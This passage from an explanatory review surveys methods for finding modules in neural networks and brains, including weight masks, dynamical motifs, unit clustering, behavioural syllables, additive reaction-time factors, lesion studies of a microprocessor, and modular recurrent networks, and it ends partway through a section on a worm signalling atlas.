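The second term pushes every score down with a strength set by α, so a weight tends to be kept only if the subtask depends on it. At the end, the algorithm keeps the weights with a p above 0.5 and removes the rest. It runs the network with masks of ones and zeros, and uses a smooth approximation only to calculate the adjustments. Fractional masks would be simpler to train, but they would rescale the weights and might give the network a function it never had.

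Csordás and colleagues looked at whether a network specialises, meaning that it uses different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses modules, meaning that it uses the same weights whenever a function recurs.

To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units. The masks for the two operations overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, so the networks did specialise to some degree. A feedforward network with the mask for one operation tended to perform that operation even when the input called for the other. A masked LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, tended to produce invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

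The size of an overlap is hard to interpret by itself. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. If addition used 100 weights and multiplication used those 100 plus 280 more, only 26 per cent (100/380) of the weights in use would be shared, even though multiplication used every weight that addition did. Csordás and colleagues therefore relied mainly on how accuracy changed when they removed weights.

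### The same operation learned twice

The researchers tested whether networks reuse weights by giving them four numbers, a, b, c and d, and training them to output both a + b and c + d, again keeping two digits. Each sum had its own input and output units. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, so it could have used the same hidden weights for both. The researchers trained a mask for each sum, then inverted each mask to keep only the weights that its sum did not need.

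| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | only those for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | all except those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | only those for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | all except those for a + b | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 1 per cent. Removing the weights for one sum ruined that sum and left the other nearly intact, and removing the weights for the other sum had much the same effect in reverse. The networks had evidently learned addition twice. The LSTM showed a clean double dissociation between two copies of the same operation, so a double dissociation alone does not show that two parts compute different things.

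The same failure to reuse weights appeared when a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled. The network could have learned a new first layer to undo each shuffle and reused its later layers, but it shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of free ones. Sharing in the later layers increased significantly when Csordás and colleagues initialized the masks to strongly favour weights already in use, so reuse was possible but ordinary training did not lead to it.

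Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing makes it difficult for networks to reuse modules. To reuse an adder, a network must bring numbers from different places to it in the same format and send the results to different destinations. In an ordinary network, the weights that move a signal also transform it, so it may be easier to learn a second adder where the numbers already are.

They also applied masks to SCAN, a set of written commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into a sequence of moves. They first trained the networks on commands of every kind, then trained masks on a selection that included "jump" by itself but not in combination with other words. The masked networks did badly on the missing combinations, and in one LSTM the mask had removed almost half the output-layer weights for the jump move. They argue that if the network had applied one general rule to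 every verb, the mask would have had to keep that rule for the other verbs, and "jump" would have worked too.

This argument is weaker than the one from double addition. Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, and the penalty rewards any small subnetwork that handles the selected commands. The mask may have found a shortcut that the full network does not normally use. The inverted masks in the addition experiment help to rule this out, because they show that the full network loses the sum without those weights. (In large language models, researchers often use attribution patching, a faster estimate of the effect of replacing a part's activity, instead of training masks.)

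Csordás and colleagues also found weights specific to particular classes in image classifiers. They trained a mask over the network's weights on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, leaving the output layer intact, and repeated this with each class left out in turn. Accuracy fell sharply on the omitted class but only slightly on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which often share their blue backgrounds.

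### Dynamical modules

Jaeger and Monk divide up the activity of the whole system, whereas clusters and masks pick out sets of units or weights. The state of a network is the list of its units' activities at one moment. An attractor is a state, or a repeating sequence of states, that the network settles into. Its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it.

An invented network of three on/off units shows how this works. At each step, unit A turns on if unit B was off and otherwise turns off. Unit B follows the same rule with respect to A, and unit C copies the previous value of A. If A starts on and B off, they stay that way, and C is on from the next step. If A starts off and B on, they stay that way, and C is off from the next step. If A and B start out the same, they switch on and off together forever, with C one step behind. The network's eight states therefore fall into three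 basins of two, two and four states.

With the same wiring, three units can store a choice or produce a rhythm, depending only on their starting state. All three take part in both, so no way of dividing the units would separate the memory from the rhythm.

Jaeger and Monk define a dynamical module as an elementary activity-function that stays recognisable across a range of contexts. For on/off networks, they define these modules exactly, as the smallest patterns of activity that together make up all the attractors. In one network they describe, an algorithm divided the four attractors, three of them cycles, into six such patterns. The sets of units behind the patterns overlapped heavily, and the wiring showed little sign of modules.

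The overlap between dynamical and structural modules varies from system to system. Jaeger and Monk discuss gene networks that can either spread a state from cell to cell or make each cell suppress it in its neighbours, depending on a signal from the tissue. In what they call hybrid circuits, separate sets of genes carry out the two activities, so the modules coincide, while in emergent circuits the same genes carry out both. Most of the networks fall in between.

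A division of this kind can greatly simplify a system. In a model of the yeast cell cycle, it helped reduce the network to four components that still went through qualitatively the same cycle. But the exact method requires a list of attractors, and a network of 256 on/off units has 2²⁵⁶ states. In systems with graded activity, such as most neural networks, investigators have to start from activities that seem interesting. Jaeger and Monk accept that this approach may miss some regimes and that a more basic division may exist.

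### Shared dynamical motifs

Driscoll and colleagues took this approach with recurrent networks trained on up to 15 tasks of the kind that Yang and colleagues had used. Without noise, the activity h of all the units changes according to

τ dh/dt = −h + f(Wh + Vu + b)

Here u is the input, W holds the weights between the units, V holds the weights from the inputs, b holds the biases, and f is the activation function. The constant τ sets how quickly activity changes. A fixed point is a state in which the right-hand side is zero, so activity stops changing. Nearby activity may flow towards the point or away from it. The input is constant within each period of a task, such as the stimulus, memory or response period, so each period has its own fixed points. A dynamical motif is the pattern of flow around a set of fixed points that carries out a computation.

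To remember a direction, for example, the networks used a ring of fixed points. The stimulus moved the activity to one place on the ring, where it stayed after the stimulus ended. During the memory period, the ring lay in directions of activity that the output weights did not transmit. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring rotated into directions that affected the output.

To find out whether two tasks shared a motif, Driscoll and colleagues blended their inputs:

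u = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and tracked the fixed points. They counted a fixed point as shared if it moved smoothly from one task to the other. Responding towards a remembered stimulus and responding away from it used the same ring. They found no shared stimulus motif between two tasks that differed in both the direction and the timing of the response, since the relevant fixed point jumped partway through. This jump doesn't rule out a shared motif, because a different path between the two inputs might have been smooth.

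The motifs help explain why lesions have selective effects. Silencing the cluster of units that varied most during delayed responses impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. It hardly moved the fixed points for the stimulus period, but the ring no longer rotated properly towards the output. The match between clusters and motifs is only approximate. The cut-off that separated the clusters was arbitrary, and two of the six motifs in the lesion examples required silencing a pair of neighbouring clusters.

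Networks could also reuse motifs in new tasks. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on two tasks that together contained everything needed for a third, responding away from a remembered stimulus. They then froze all the weights except those from a new input that signalled the third task. The network learned this task about as quickly as one trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never been trained to respond away from a stimulus learned much more slowly or failed.

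This looks like the reuse that Csordás and colleagues failed to find. A likely reason is that the two sums in their study had separate inputs and outputs, while all the tasks of Driscoll and colleagues used the same ones and so needed no routing. Csordás and colleagues had also concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. Similarity still matters when the inputs and outputs are the same, since some of the tasks of Driscoll and colleagues had no motif in common. Scarce resources are a less likely explanation, because much larger networks trained without noise also shared motifs.

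### Upstream and downstream clusters

FTV describes how units respond to inputs, while a mask depends on what the weights do for the output. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether upstream evidence of the first kind and downstream evidence of the second lead to the same modules. They used four measures of the similarity between two units, all of which ignore sign:

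| Measure | Evidence | Two units are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | upstream | their activity varies together across inputs |
| Input sensitivity | upstream | the same small changes to the input affect both |
| Output sensitivity | downstream | small changes in either affect the outputs in the same way |
| Loss Hessian | downstream | a change in one alters how strongly the error depends on the other |

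Grouping hidden units by the inputs that affect them can give different modules from grouping them by the outputs they affect. In a small invented network, hidden units 1 and 2 copy the first input, and units 3 and 4 copy the second. The first output adds units 1 and 3, and the second adds units 2 and 4. Input sensitivity therefore gives the groups {1,2} and {3,4}, while output sensitivity gives {1,3} and {2,4}. The adjusted Rand index between the two groupings is −0.5. The wiring favours neither grouping, because the links connect the network's eight nodes in a ring.

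Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached 80 per cent accuracy. They calculated each measure with and without rescaling, which made eight versions, and searched each layer for the grouping with the highest Q. The upstream measures mostly produced similar groupings, and so did the downstream measures. But the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones, even though each comparison was within the same layer of the same trained network.

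Much of the agreement among the downstream measures already existed in networks with random weights, but the upstream measures came to agree only through training. Training also slightly narrowed the gap between the families.

These were small networks with a single task, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that digit recognition may have no meaningful modular solution. In the recurrent networks of Yang and colleagues, clusters found from activity did predict the effects of lesions, perhaps because those networks had learned many tasks with separable parts. The two kinds of evidence can therefore agree, but an investigator who has only recordings can't assume that they do.

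Lange and colleagues had also expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. Instead, it raised Q more than any other setting they tried. The number of clusters barely changed, so the higher Q did not mean that the networks had divided the work into more parts. The units within each cluster had become near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could stand in when dropout switched another off. Lange and colleagues suggest that this redundancy may also explain why dropout made the weights more clustered in the experiments of Filan and colleagues.

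## How are modules found from behaviour?

A behavioural decomposition can divide behaviour itself, which produces a list of actions, or divide the brain by which behaviours fail after damage, which produces a list of brain parts. Neither method shows that the two lists match item by item, with one brain part for each action.

### Syllables of mouse movement

People who label films of animals by hand tend to find the units they already have words for, such as running or rearing. Wiltschko, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping Sub-Second Structure in Mouse Behavior*, described a method that finds recurring movements without such labels. Motion sequencing, or MoSeq, films a mouse from above with a depth camera, which records the height of the visible parts of its body. A program reduces each frame to a short list of numbers, x, that describes the mouse's pose. A statistical model then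 looks for stretches of film in which the pose keeps changing according to one rule. In its simplest form, the rule for a unit of behaviour s is

xₜ = Aₛxₜ₋₁ + bₛ + noise

Here xₜ is the pose in frame t, and each unit has its own numbers A and b. For example, the rule for a rear might make the front of the body keep rising. After each frame, the mouse either continues with the same unit or switches to another, with probabilities that depend on the current unit. The fitting procedure repeatedly revises the rules, the probabilities and the frame labels to find the combination that best explains the film.

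In *Q&A*, Datta (2019), who heads the laboratory that developed the method, calls the units "syllables" and the probabilities that link them "grammar". A syllable lasts about 300 milliseconds on average. In half an hour of film of a mouse in a featureless container, about 40 syllables typically cover 95 per cent of the mouse's behaviour. The model finds more syllables when it has more film, so the inventory is not fixed.

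Some of the boundaries reflect the model's assumptions. It assigns exactly one syllable to every frame, so a mouse that walked while chewing would get a separate syllable for the combination. The researchers also tune the model to detect structure lasting less than a second, although syllables can last longer. Another method, MotionMapper, groups similar movements and can capture fast and slow behaviours together, but it ignores the order of movements, which helps to show where one unit ends and the next begins.

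There is some evidence that MoSeq's syllables are not artefacts of the method. MoSeq found no syllables in synthetic data that had none, and it predicted new behaviour better than models that treated movement as continuous. But predicting well does not show that one set of syllables is the correct one. Datta expects a deep network to predict behaviour even better without producing an explicit list of syllables.

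Syllables can also show more precisely what brain damage does. Mice that smell a chemical from foxes normally freeze and avoid the source, and Datta reports that they do so by arranging their usual syllables into new sequences. After lesions of the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, mice no longer showed these fearful behaviours, although their syllables were intact. This suggests that the lesion disrupted the assembly of sequences, though an experimenter who had scored only freezing and avoidance might have concluded that it removed fear.

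Even sequences of syllables need not match familiar behaviours. *Social context restructures behavioral syntax in mice* reports that individual sequences did not map onto specific behaviours, including one mouse approaching or leaving another.

### Taxonomies of skills

To divide up mental skills, researchers often give many tests to many people and group the tests whose scores rise and fall together. Suppose people who remember lists of digits well also tend to remember the positions of dots well, but are no better than others at suppressing a habit. The two memory tests then form one group, which a psychologist might label "working memory".

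The groups don't always match psychologists' labels. Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Doesn't Think the Way You Think It Does* describes a 2019 project in which the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack and colleagues collected data from tests of working memory, response inhibition and learning, and sorted the data with machine learning. The resulting groups cut across the traditional categories, and some had no obvious name.

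A taxonomy based on correlations across people describes how people differ, which is not the same as how a mind is built. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but arms and legs are separate parts. Two skills might likewise correlate because the same schools teach both. A process that everyone performs equally well would not show up in the correlations.

### Separate modifiability

*Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001) considers how to divide the mental process behind a single task. Two parts of the process, A and B, are modules if each can be changed without changing the other. To show this, an experimenter looks for a factor F that influences A but not B, and a factor G that influences B but not A.

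Modules are easiest to find from behaviour when each part of the process has its own measure. Sternberg's example is an experiment by Seth Roberts with ten rats that had learned to press a lever for food. Food normally became available a fixed time after a signal came on. On some trials no food came, and the rats pressed faster and faster until about the usual time, then slowed down. Roberts varied the usual time and the share of trials with food, and measured when the pressing peaked and how fast it was then.

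| Change | Effect on time of peak | Effect on rate at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Food after 40 seconds instead of 20 | +20 seconds (± 1) | −1.3 presses a minute (± 2.5) |
| Food on 80% of trials instead of 20% | +1.1 seconds (± 1.0) | +42 presses a minute (± 5) |

Changing the usual time of food shifted the time of the peak, and changing the chance of food altered its height. This supports a division into an internal clock and a process that uses the clock to control pressing. The argument needs all four numbers. If Roberts had varied only the time of food, the rate at the peak might have stayed the same because nothing could change it. The increase of 42 presses when the chance of food changed rules this out. The margins of error matter too, since an imprecise experiment could easily miss a real change.

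### Adding up reaction times

Often the only available measure reflects the whole process. Suppose a task has two stages, A and B, and B starts when A ends. If F influences only A and G influences only B, then

reaction time = T_A(F) + T_B(G)

where T_A and T_B are the durations of the stages. A change in F then adds the same amount of time whatever the level of G. This is the basis of the additive-factor method.

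For example, people might see a digit and have to say a number aloud. The digit is either clear or obscured by extra dots. The correct answer is either the digit's own name or, under a less familiar rule, the name of another digit. Some invented average times, in milliseconds, show the pattern:

| | Familiar rule | Unfamiliar rule | Cost of the unfamiliar rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 450 | 570 | 120 |
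| Obscured digit | 530 | 650 | 120 |
| Cost of the dots | 80 | 80 | |

The dots slow responses by 80 milliseconds under either rule, as expected if identifying the digit and choosing the answer are separate stages. If the slowest condition took 710 milliseconds instead of 650, the dots would add 80 milliseconds under the familiar rule and 140 under the unfamiliar one. The two factors would then interact, which in a stage model means that they both affect at least one of the same stages.

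Sanders, Wijnen and Van Arkel ran an experiment of this kind in 1982, with 16 people and a third factor, a night without sleep. Sternberg reports that the effects of the dots and the rule were additive. Lack of sleep added 17 milliseconds when the digits were clear and 98 when they were obscured, but it did not increase the delay caused by the unfamiliar rule. An additive model of the rule and sleep came within about 1 millisecond of the observed averages. Lack of sleep therefore seemed to slow identifying the digit but not choosing the answer.

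*The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (Sternberg, 2013) gives another example, from the Stroop task. In this task, people name the colour a word is printed in, and the word may name a different colour. The strength of the colour and the conflict between colour and word had additive effects on reaction time.

Additive effects are consistent with stages but don't prove that stages exist. In many current models, one process passes on partial results before it finishes, so the processes are not stages in the sense the method requires. A failed search for suitable factors doesn't prove much either, because other factors might have worked. Even a successful search only divides a process into parts that can be modified separately, and Sternberg leaves open whether such parts always run on separate parts of the brain.

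### What a double dissociation leaves open

Neuropsychologists more often compare different tasks. They may take a double dissociation, in which one patient fails only at task X and another fails only at task Y, as evidence that the tasks depend on different modules. The first patient alone would be weaker evidence, because X might be the harder task and suffer first from any damage. The second patient makes that explanation much less likely, but damage to a system without modules can still produce both patterns of failure.

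Suppose a row of nine units contributes to two tasks, X and Y. Unit 1 contributes 9 points to X and 1 to Y, unit 2 contributes 8 and 2, and so on up to unit 9, which contributes 1 and 9. Each task normally gets 45 points and fails if it loses more than half of them. If units 1 to 3 are removed, X loses 24 points and fails, while Y loses only 6 and survives. Removing units 7 to 9 has the opposite effect. This is a clean double dissociation, yet every unit contributes to both tasks and the row has no natural boundary.

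Another difficulty is that tasks share steps. Reading a word aloud and naming a picture both begin with vision and end with speech. A double dissociation between them could come from damage to a step used only in reading and damage to a step used only in naming. This would not make reading and naming separate modules, or show how many modules the shared steps involve. Sternberg argues that researchers need a theory of each task to infer parts from dissociated tasks, and that the dissociation itself barely tests those theories. Even parts that dissociate cleanly may do the same job, like the two copies of addition that Csordás and colleagues found.

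A lesion can also fail to reveal a part that matters. *Modules and brain mapping* (2011) describes two patients who could still read after damage to only one of several regions in the left half of the brain, while a third patient, with damage to all of them, had trouble reading. The single lesions alone would have suggested that reading needs none of these regions, so researchers have to compare patients with different combinations of damage. Other regions may also take over from a damaged one, and the effect of a lesion can depend on earlier training.

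### Lesions in a microprocessor

It is hard to check whether lesions reveal the true parts of a brain, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried neuroscientists' methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and Commodore 64. They simulated the chip from a full map of its wiring, which covered 3,510 transistors, or tiny electronic switches.

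The three "behaviours" were the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by holding it permanently on, then checked whether the chip still drew the first picture of each game.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
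| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the stated total.)

A transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* and another needed only for *Space Invaders* would form a double dissociation. But no part of the chip is specialised for either game. A game is a list of instructions in memory, and the chip runs every game with the same few circuits, which fetch and decode instructions, hold numbers and do arithmetic on them. The transistors that mattered for only one game help with simple jobs such as adding two numbers. Presumably that game's code needed an operation, before its first picture, that the other two did not. A fourth game might need the same operation, in which case it would be misleading to name the transistor after *Donkey Kong*.

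The chip does have modules, which engineers have named. Sorting transistors by game didn't reveal them, because each game uses many operations and most of those operations are common to all the games.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains, which do far more in parallel and usually survive the loss of a single cell. Those differences might make the effects of brain lesions less dramatic, but the problem would remain, because a task can still combine several operations that other tasks also use.

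### Better tasks and better interventions

Jonas and Kording think that lesions would have been much more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation, or if they had controlled exactly which instruction it was executing. Suppose one program only adds numbers and another only copies them. Both need the circuits that fetch instructions, so a transistor that only the adding program needs is a good candidate for part of the adder. It could also belong to the circuit that recognises the add instruction. A third program that used the adder through a different instruction could help distinguish the two.

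Comparing the programs works only if the change from copying to adding leaves the other steps unchanged. Brain-imaging researchers call this assumption pure insertion. *Modules and brain mapping* describes how early studies added a process to a task and attributed the extra brain activity to that process alone. Researchers later moved to designs that vary at least two factors at once to check for interactions, much as in the additive-factor method.

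A lesion or a pulse of magnetic stimulation can be one of the factors. For example, stimulating a region might increase the effect of obscured digits on performance but not the effect of an unfamiliar rule. The experiment would then link the region to a step within the task, rather than only to the task as a whole. Sternberg notes that such interventions also avoid a weakness of brain recordings, which can pick up activity that the task doesn't need.

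Well-chosen tasks can reveal modules, as when Yang and colleagues used lesions to separate the selection of a stimulus from the decision about it. This is harder in animals, because few if any behaviours depend on only one aspect of the brain. Experimenters also need some idea of which operations to look for. Jonas and Kording point out that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip contained them, but watching it run games would hardly have suggested the idea.

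### Behaviours and their components

Everyday words such as "memory" and "fear" may be a poor guide to the parts of a brain, just as the names of games are a poor guide to the parts of the chip that runs them. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett says in Quanta Magazine that scientists have searched for more than a century, without success, for boundaries in the brain between thinking, feeling, deciding and remembering. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux objects to calling the amygdala the brain's fear centre. In his account, it processes threats and triggers responses to them, while the feeling of fear arises in the prefrontal cortex and related areas. A drug that makes animals less timid might therefore do little for a person's anxiety.

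Even within one task, which brain regions matter can depend on the stimuli. Elisabeth Murray and others had people and monkeys choose between two images, and varied how much the images resembled each other. The perirhinal cortex, which textbooks treat as part of the memory system, affected performance only when the images' features overlapped to an intermediate degree. A lesion study could therefore find the region essential or irrelevant to the task, depending on the images used.

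The old labels are still useful. Researchers agree that the visual cortex enables sight and that the hippocampus is essential for memory. Some see no need for new categories, as long as everyone remembers that a "memory" network also does other things.

Blood (2022), in *De-anthropomorphizing brain mapping*, suggests that one reason for the poor fit is that a brain region may contribute a component that is not itself a behaviour, just as steel and rubber are components of a car but are not cars. Blood's example is dystonia, a movement disorder in which opposing muscles often contract at the same time. The usual explanation is that the brain fails to suppress competing movements. Blood argues that this should produce random movements, whereas dystonia has a characteristic appearance. In healthy people, contracting both muscles weakly might steady the body and help to control the speed and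 precision of movement. Dystonia would then occur when the normal signal for this contraction is far too strong.

If this is right, many behaviours use the same stiffening component in different amounts, along with stored programs for basic movements. The stiffening component would be very hard to notice in healthy people because the components blend smoothly. A disorder could expose it, but naming it after the most visibly abnormal behaviour, such as posture, would misdescribe what it does. Salatiello describes related modules in the spinal cord, which encode patterns of muscle activation that the body can reuse in different movements.

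Blood's account of dystonia is a hypothesis that the article does not test. A characteristic appearance could also have a simpler cause, such as a fault that always affects the same circuit. Blood accepts that the idea may not apply to perception and thought, and that some components, such as those for reflexes or recognising faces, may match the categories people already use quite closely.

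## Do anatomical and wiring modules match functional ones?

Two densely wired groups of neurons may not do different jobs. Whether they do is hard to test in a brain, because researchers can't rewire it at will and see whether its functions change to match. In an artificial network, they can build the modules into the wiring, train the network on a task with two separable parts, and check whether each module handles one part.

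### Two modules, two digits

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, ran this experiment on recurrent networks made of two modules. In the main version, each module had 25 units with every possible connection between them, and received its own picture of a handwritten digit. A fraction p of the 625 possible connections in each direction linked the two modules. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if one was odd and the other even. An obvious way to divide the task is that each module can recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

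The choice of p fixes the modularity score Q. A share 1/(1 + p) of all the connections lies inside the modules, and the share expected by chance is one half, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every possible link between the modules exists, and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as these links disappear. When p is 0.1, about 62 links run in each direction and Q is 0.41, which many people would take as a clear sign of modules.

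Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

| Measure | Procedure | A module is specialised if |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | freeze the network, then train a new one to name a digit from one module's activity | its activity reveals one digit but not the other |
| Ablation | train a readout to name the digits from both modules, then mask one module | the loss spoils the naming of only one digit |
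| Correlation | hold one digit fixed and vary the other | its activity stays similar only when one particular digit is fixed |

Each measure gives a number M for each module-digit pair. The rescaled value is (M − b)/(1 − b), where b is the value of M when the module has no link to the digit, such as the 10 per cent accuracy of guessing among ten digits. A module's score is its rescaled value for one digit minus its rescaled value for the other. The specialisation of the whole network is half the absolute difference between the two modules' scores.

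For example, suppose a probe identifies a module's own digit 91 per cent of the time and the other digit 28 per cent of the time. The rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.2, so the module scores 0.7. If the other module is its mirror image, it scores −0.7, and the network's specialisation is 0.7. Even the ideal division of labour would give a specialisation of 0.89 rather than 1, because a probe can identify the other digit one time in five from a module that encodes whether that digit is odd or even.

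In the trained networks, specialisation was still weak when Q was above 0.4, and all three measures rose sharply only as Q came close to its maximum. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) reported an earlier version of the experiment, with modules of 100 units and partly different measures. Two of its three measures did not start to rise until Q passed 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible links between the modules existed. At a Q of 0.35, the networks showed little or no specialisation.

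The likely reason is that nothing in the training discouraged the modules from exchanging more than one bit. Extra links also made the networks more accurate. But all three measures depend on what information a module's activity contains, so it is hard to tell from them whether the module worked out that information or received it. If one module recognised a digit and sent the answer to the other, both would look less specialised, even though only one had recognised it. The results are therefore better evidence that the modules shared information than that they duplicated each other's work.

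### Separable inputs and scarce resources

Béna and Goodman then varied the task and the network to see what did produce specialisation. One factor was how separable the two inputs were. Specialisation fell when they made the digits more likely to be the same, because knowing one digit then revealed a lot about the other. It increased when they replaced the digits with letters and drew each module's letters from a different set. Learning to recognise one set helps less with the other, and learning both takes more capacity.

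Resource limits also affected specialisation, but which limit mattered most depended on the inputs. If each module received only its own digit, it could get information about the other digit only through the links between modules, so the number of links had the largest effect. If both modules received both digits, module size mattered most. Specialisation then appeared when a module was too small to recognise both digits by itself, though it was weaker than with separate inputs.

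Networks also specialised more when their modules shared an output than when each module had its own and the network used the more confident answer. With separate outputs, one module often ended up determining nearly all the answers, so it needed information about both digits and scored as unspecialised. Béna and Goodman point out that a division in which one module determines the answer and another supplies context is arguably specialisation too, but their measures were not designed to detect it. Networks that had to pass each module's results through a bottleneck of only five units also specialised more.

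### Specialisation during a single trial

Béna and Goodman ran the networks for several time steps on each pair of digits and measured specialisation at every step. When the pictures stayed constant and the modules had many links between them, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, then levelled off. When the pictures contained noise that changed at each step, specialisation kept falling. Each step brought new evidence about the digits, so it was useful for the modules to keep communicating.

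They also ran trials in which each digit emerged from the noise at a random time. Neither module was specialised before the first digit appeared. Once one digit was visible, the module that received it specialised in it, and the other module, whose own digit was still hidden, gradually did the same. After the second digit appeared, each module specialised in its own digit for a while before the difference faded. The weights were the same throughout. A measurement at the end of a trial could therefore miss that the modules had specialised in different digits a few steps earlier.

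These networks were small, and the experimenters had defined their two modules in advance. Functions might have separated along some other boundary, which the measures would not have detected. Still, the task was about as favourable to specialisation as possible, and a wiring pattern that many researchers would call modular did not produce specialisation.

### Modular wiring that develops during training

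Modules may match functions better if they develop during training instead of being imposed. Béna's doctoral thesis, *Physical Constraints and Functional Demands Shape Modular Neuromorphic Intelligence* (2026), tested this by assigning every unit in a recurrent network a position in space. The positions formed a line, a circle, a grid, a cube or the layout of a particular computer chip. During training, a penalty pushed connections towards zero, more strongly for those between distant units. The comparison networks had the same average penalty, applied equally to all connections.

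The networks had to carry out a chain of functions laid out on a grid, working out at each step which row to read and then applying the function there. Networks with positions did better on sequences twice as long as those used in training, by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the layout. They were also more modular, with Q higher by an average of 0.03 to 0.13 across all the matched pairs. The difference was much larger in one set of networks with the same number of connections, where Q was 0.16 without positions and between 0.42 and 0.61 with them.

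Béna then used the Louvain method to find groups in the wiring, and lesioned each group by fixing its activity at its average for a single step. The score for a group depends on how the damage was distributed over the N functions:

S = 1 − H/log N

H is the entropy of the distribution. It is 0 if all the damage falls on one function and log N if the damage falls equally on all of them. With four functions, a group that matters for only one scores 1, a group that matters equally for two scores 0.5, and a group that matters equally for all four scores 0.

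Giving the units positions changed the average score of the wiring groups by about 0.001 or less, and the largest change was a decrease. A similar score, which measured how much each function depended on a single group, changed by less than 0.02. Grouping the units by selectivity instead of wiring gave much the same result. The networks became more modular in their connections and better at the task, but they did not divide the functions among the modules.

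Béna notes that Zhang and colleagues reported the opposite in 2025, finding that modules did line up with functions in networks with spatial constraints. The difference may lie in the tasks, since finding the right row and applying the right function are hard to separate. Another possible explanation is that Q rose only modestly on average. With two built-in modules, specialisation appeared only when Q was almost at its maximum. The maximum for four equal groups is 0.75, and even the most modular network in the set above was well below that.

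### Firing patterns and anatomy in the mouse

Neuroscientists often use brain areas defined by tissue structure (cytoarchitecture) to decide where to record and which neurons to average together. This can hide functional boundaries that don't match the borders of those areas. Le Merre, Heining and colleagues (2026), in *A prefrontal cortex map based on single-neuron activity*, avoided this problem by starting from individual neurons. They recorded 24,248 neurons in awake mice. About half of these neurons were in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in decisions and emotion.

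They described how each neuron fired at rest with three numbers: its firing rate, how irregular the gaps between its pulses were, and whether a short gap tended to follow another short gap. They sorted the neurons into eight categories and divided the prefrontal cortex into 42 small regions, each with about 200 of the most common type of neuron. They then grouped regions with a similar mix of categories.

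The prefrontal cortex has 11 anatomical areas in this scheme. One activity module closely matched one of these areas, the infralimbic area. The other modules crossed anatomical borders, and some appeared in several separate places. Maps of how neurons responded to a tone did not follow the borders either.

To study decisions, Le Merre and colleagues used another group's recordings from mice that turned a wheel left or right to centre a pattern on a screen. Of 16,148 prefrontal neurons, 1,109 fired differently depending on which way the mouse was about to turn. These neurons were concentrated in one continuous territory that covered parts of several anatomical areas. An experimenter who compared whole areas would have found such neurons in many of them and might have concluded that the function was scattered.

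The distribution of choice neurons matched the wiring somewhat better. Other researchers had already traced the connections of small prefrontal regions and scored each region's place in a hierarchy from its inputs and outputs. Regions with higher scores tended to have relatively more choice neurons (correlation of 0.48 across 39 regions). The correlation was weak for neurons that responded to the position of the pattern and absent for those that responded to tones or reward.

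Le Merre and colleagues conclude from this and similar results for firing at rest that connections, rather than cytoarchitecture, shape activity in the prefrontal cortex. The evidence favours connections, but a correlation of 0.48 accounts for only about 23 per cent of the variation between regions. A hierarchy score also places a region on a scale rather than in a group, so the study doesn't show that modules found from wiring would match the activity modules.

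No two of the activity maps matched closely overall, either. The choice territory partly overlapped with the regions rich in neurons that fire slowly and regularly, yet the choice neurons tended to fire fast. Marie Carlén, one of the researchers, suggests in Nautilus' *The Brain Might Not Function Like We Thought It Did* (2026) that the two kinds work together locally, with some neurons integrating information and others quickly encoding the information needed for a particular decision. If so, even a perfect map of regions would group together neurons that do different things. The recordings came mostly from the deep layers of the cortex and covered some areas thinly, so the study may have missed small modules that do follow the borders.

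### Signals and synapses in a worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has the most mature wiring diagram of any animal, and its nervous system is small enough to test the connections one by one. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons one at a time with a flash of light while recording the others in the worm's head. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. The atlas compares pairs rather than modules, but a wiring diagram can predict functional modules only if it predicts which neurons influence each other.

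In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. These pairs were more likely to be directly connected than pairs chosen at random, and the chance of a response fell as the shortest route through the wiring got longer. Structure and function agreed to that extent, but many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response.

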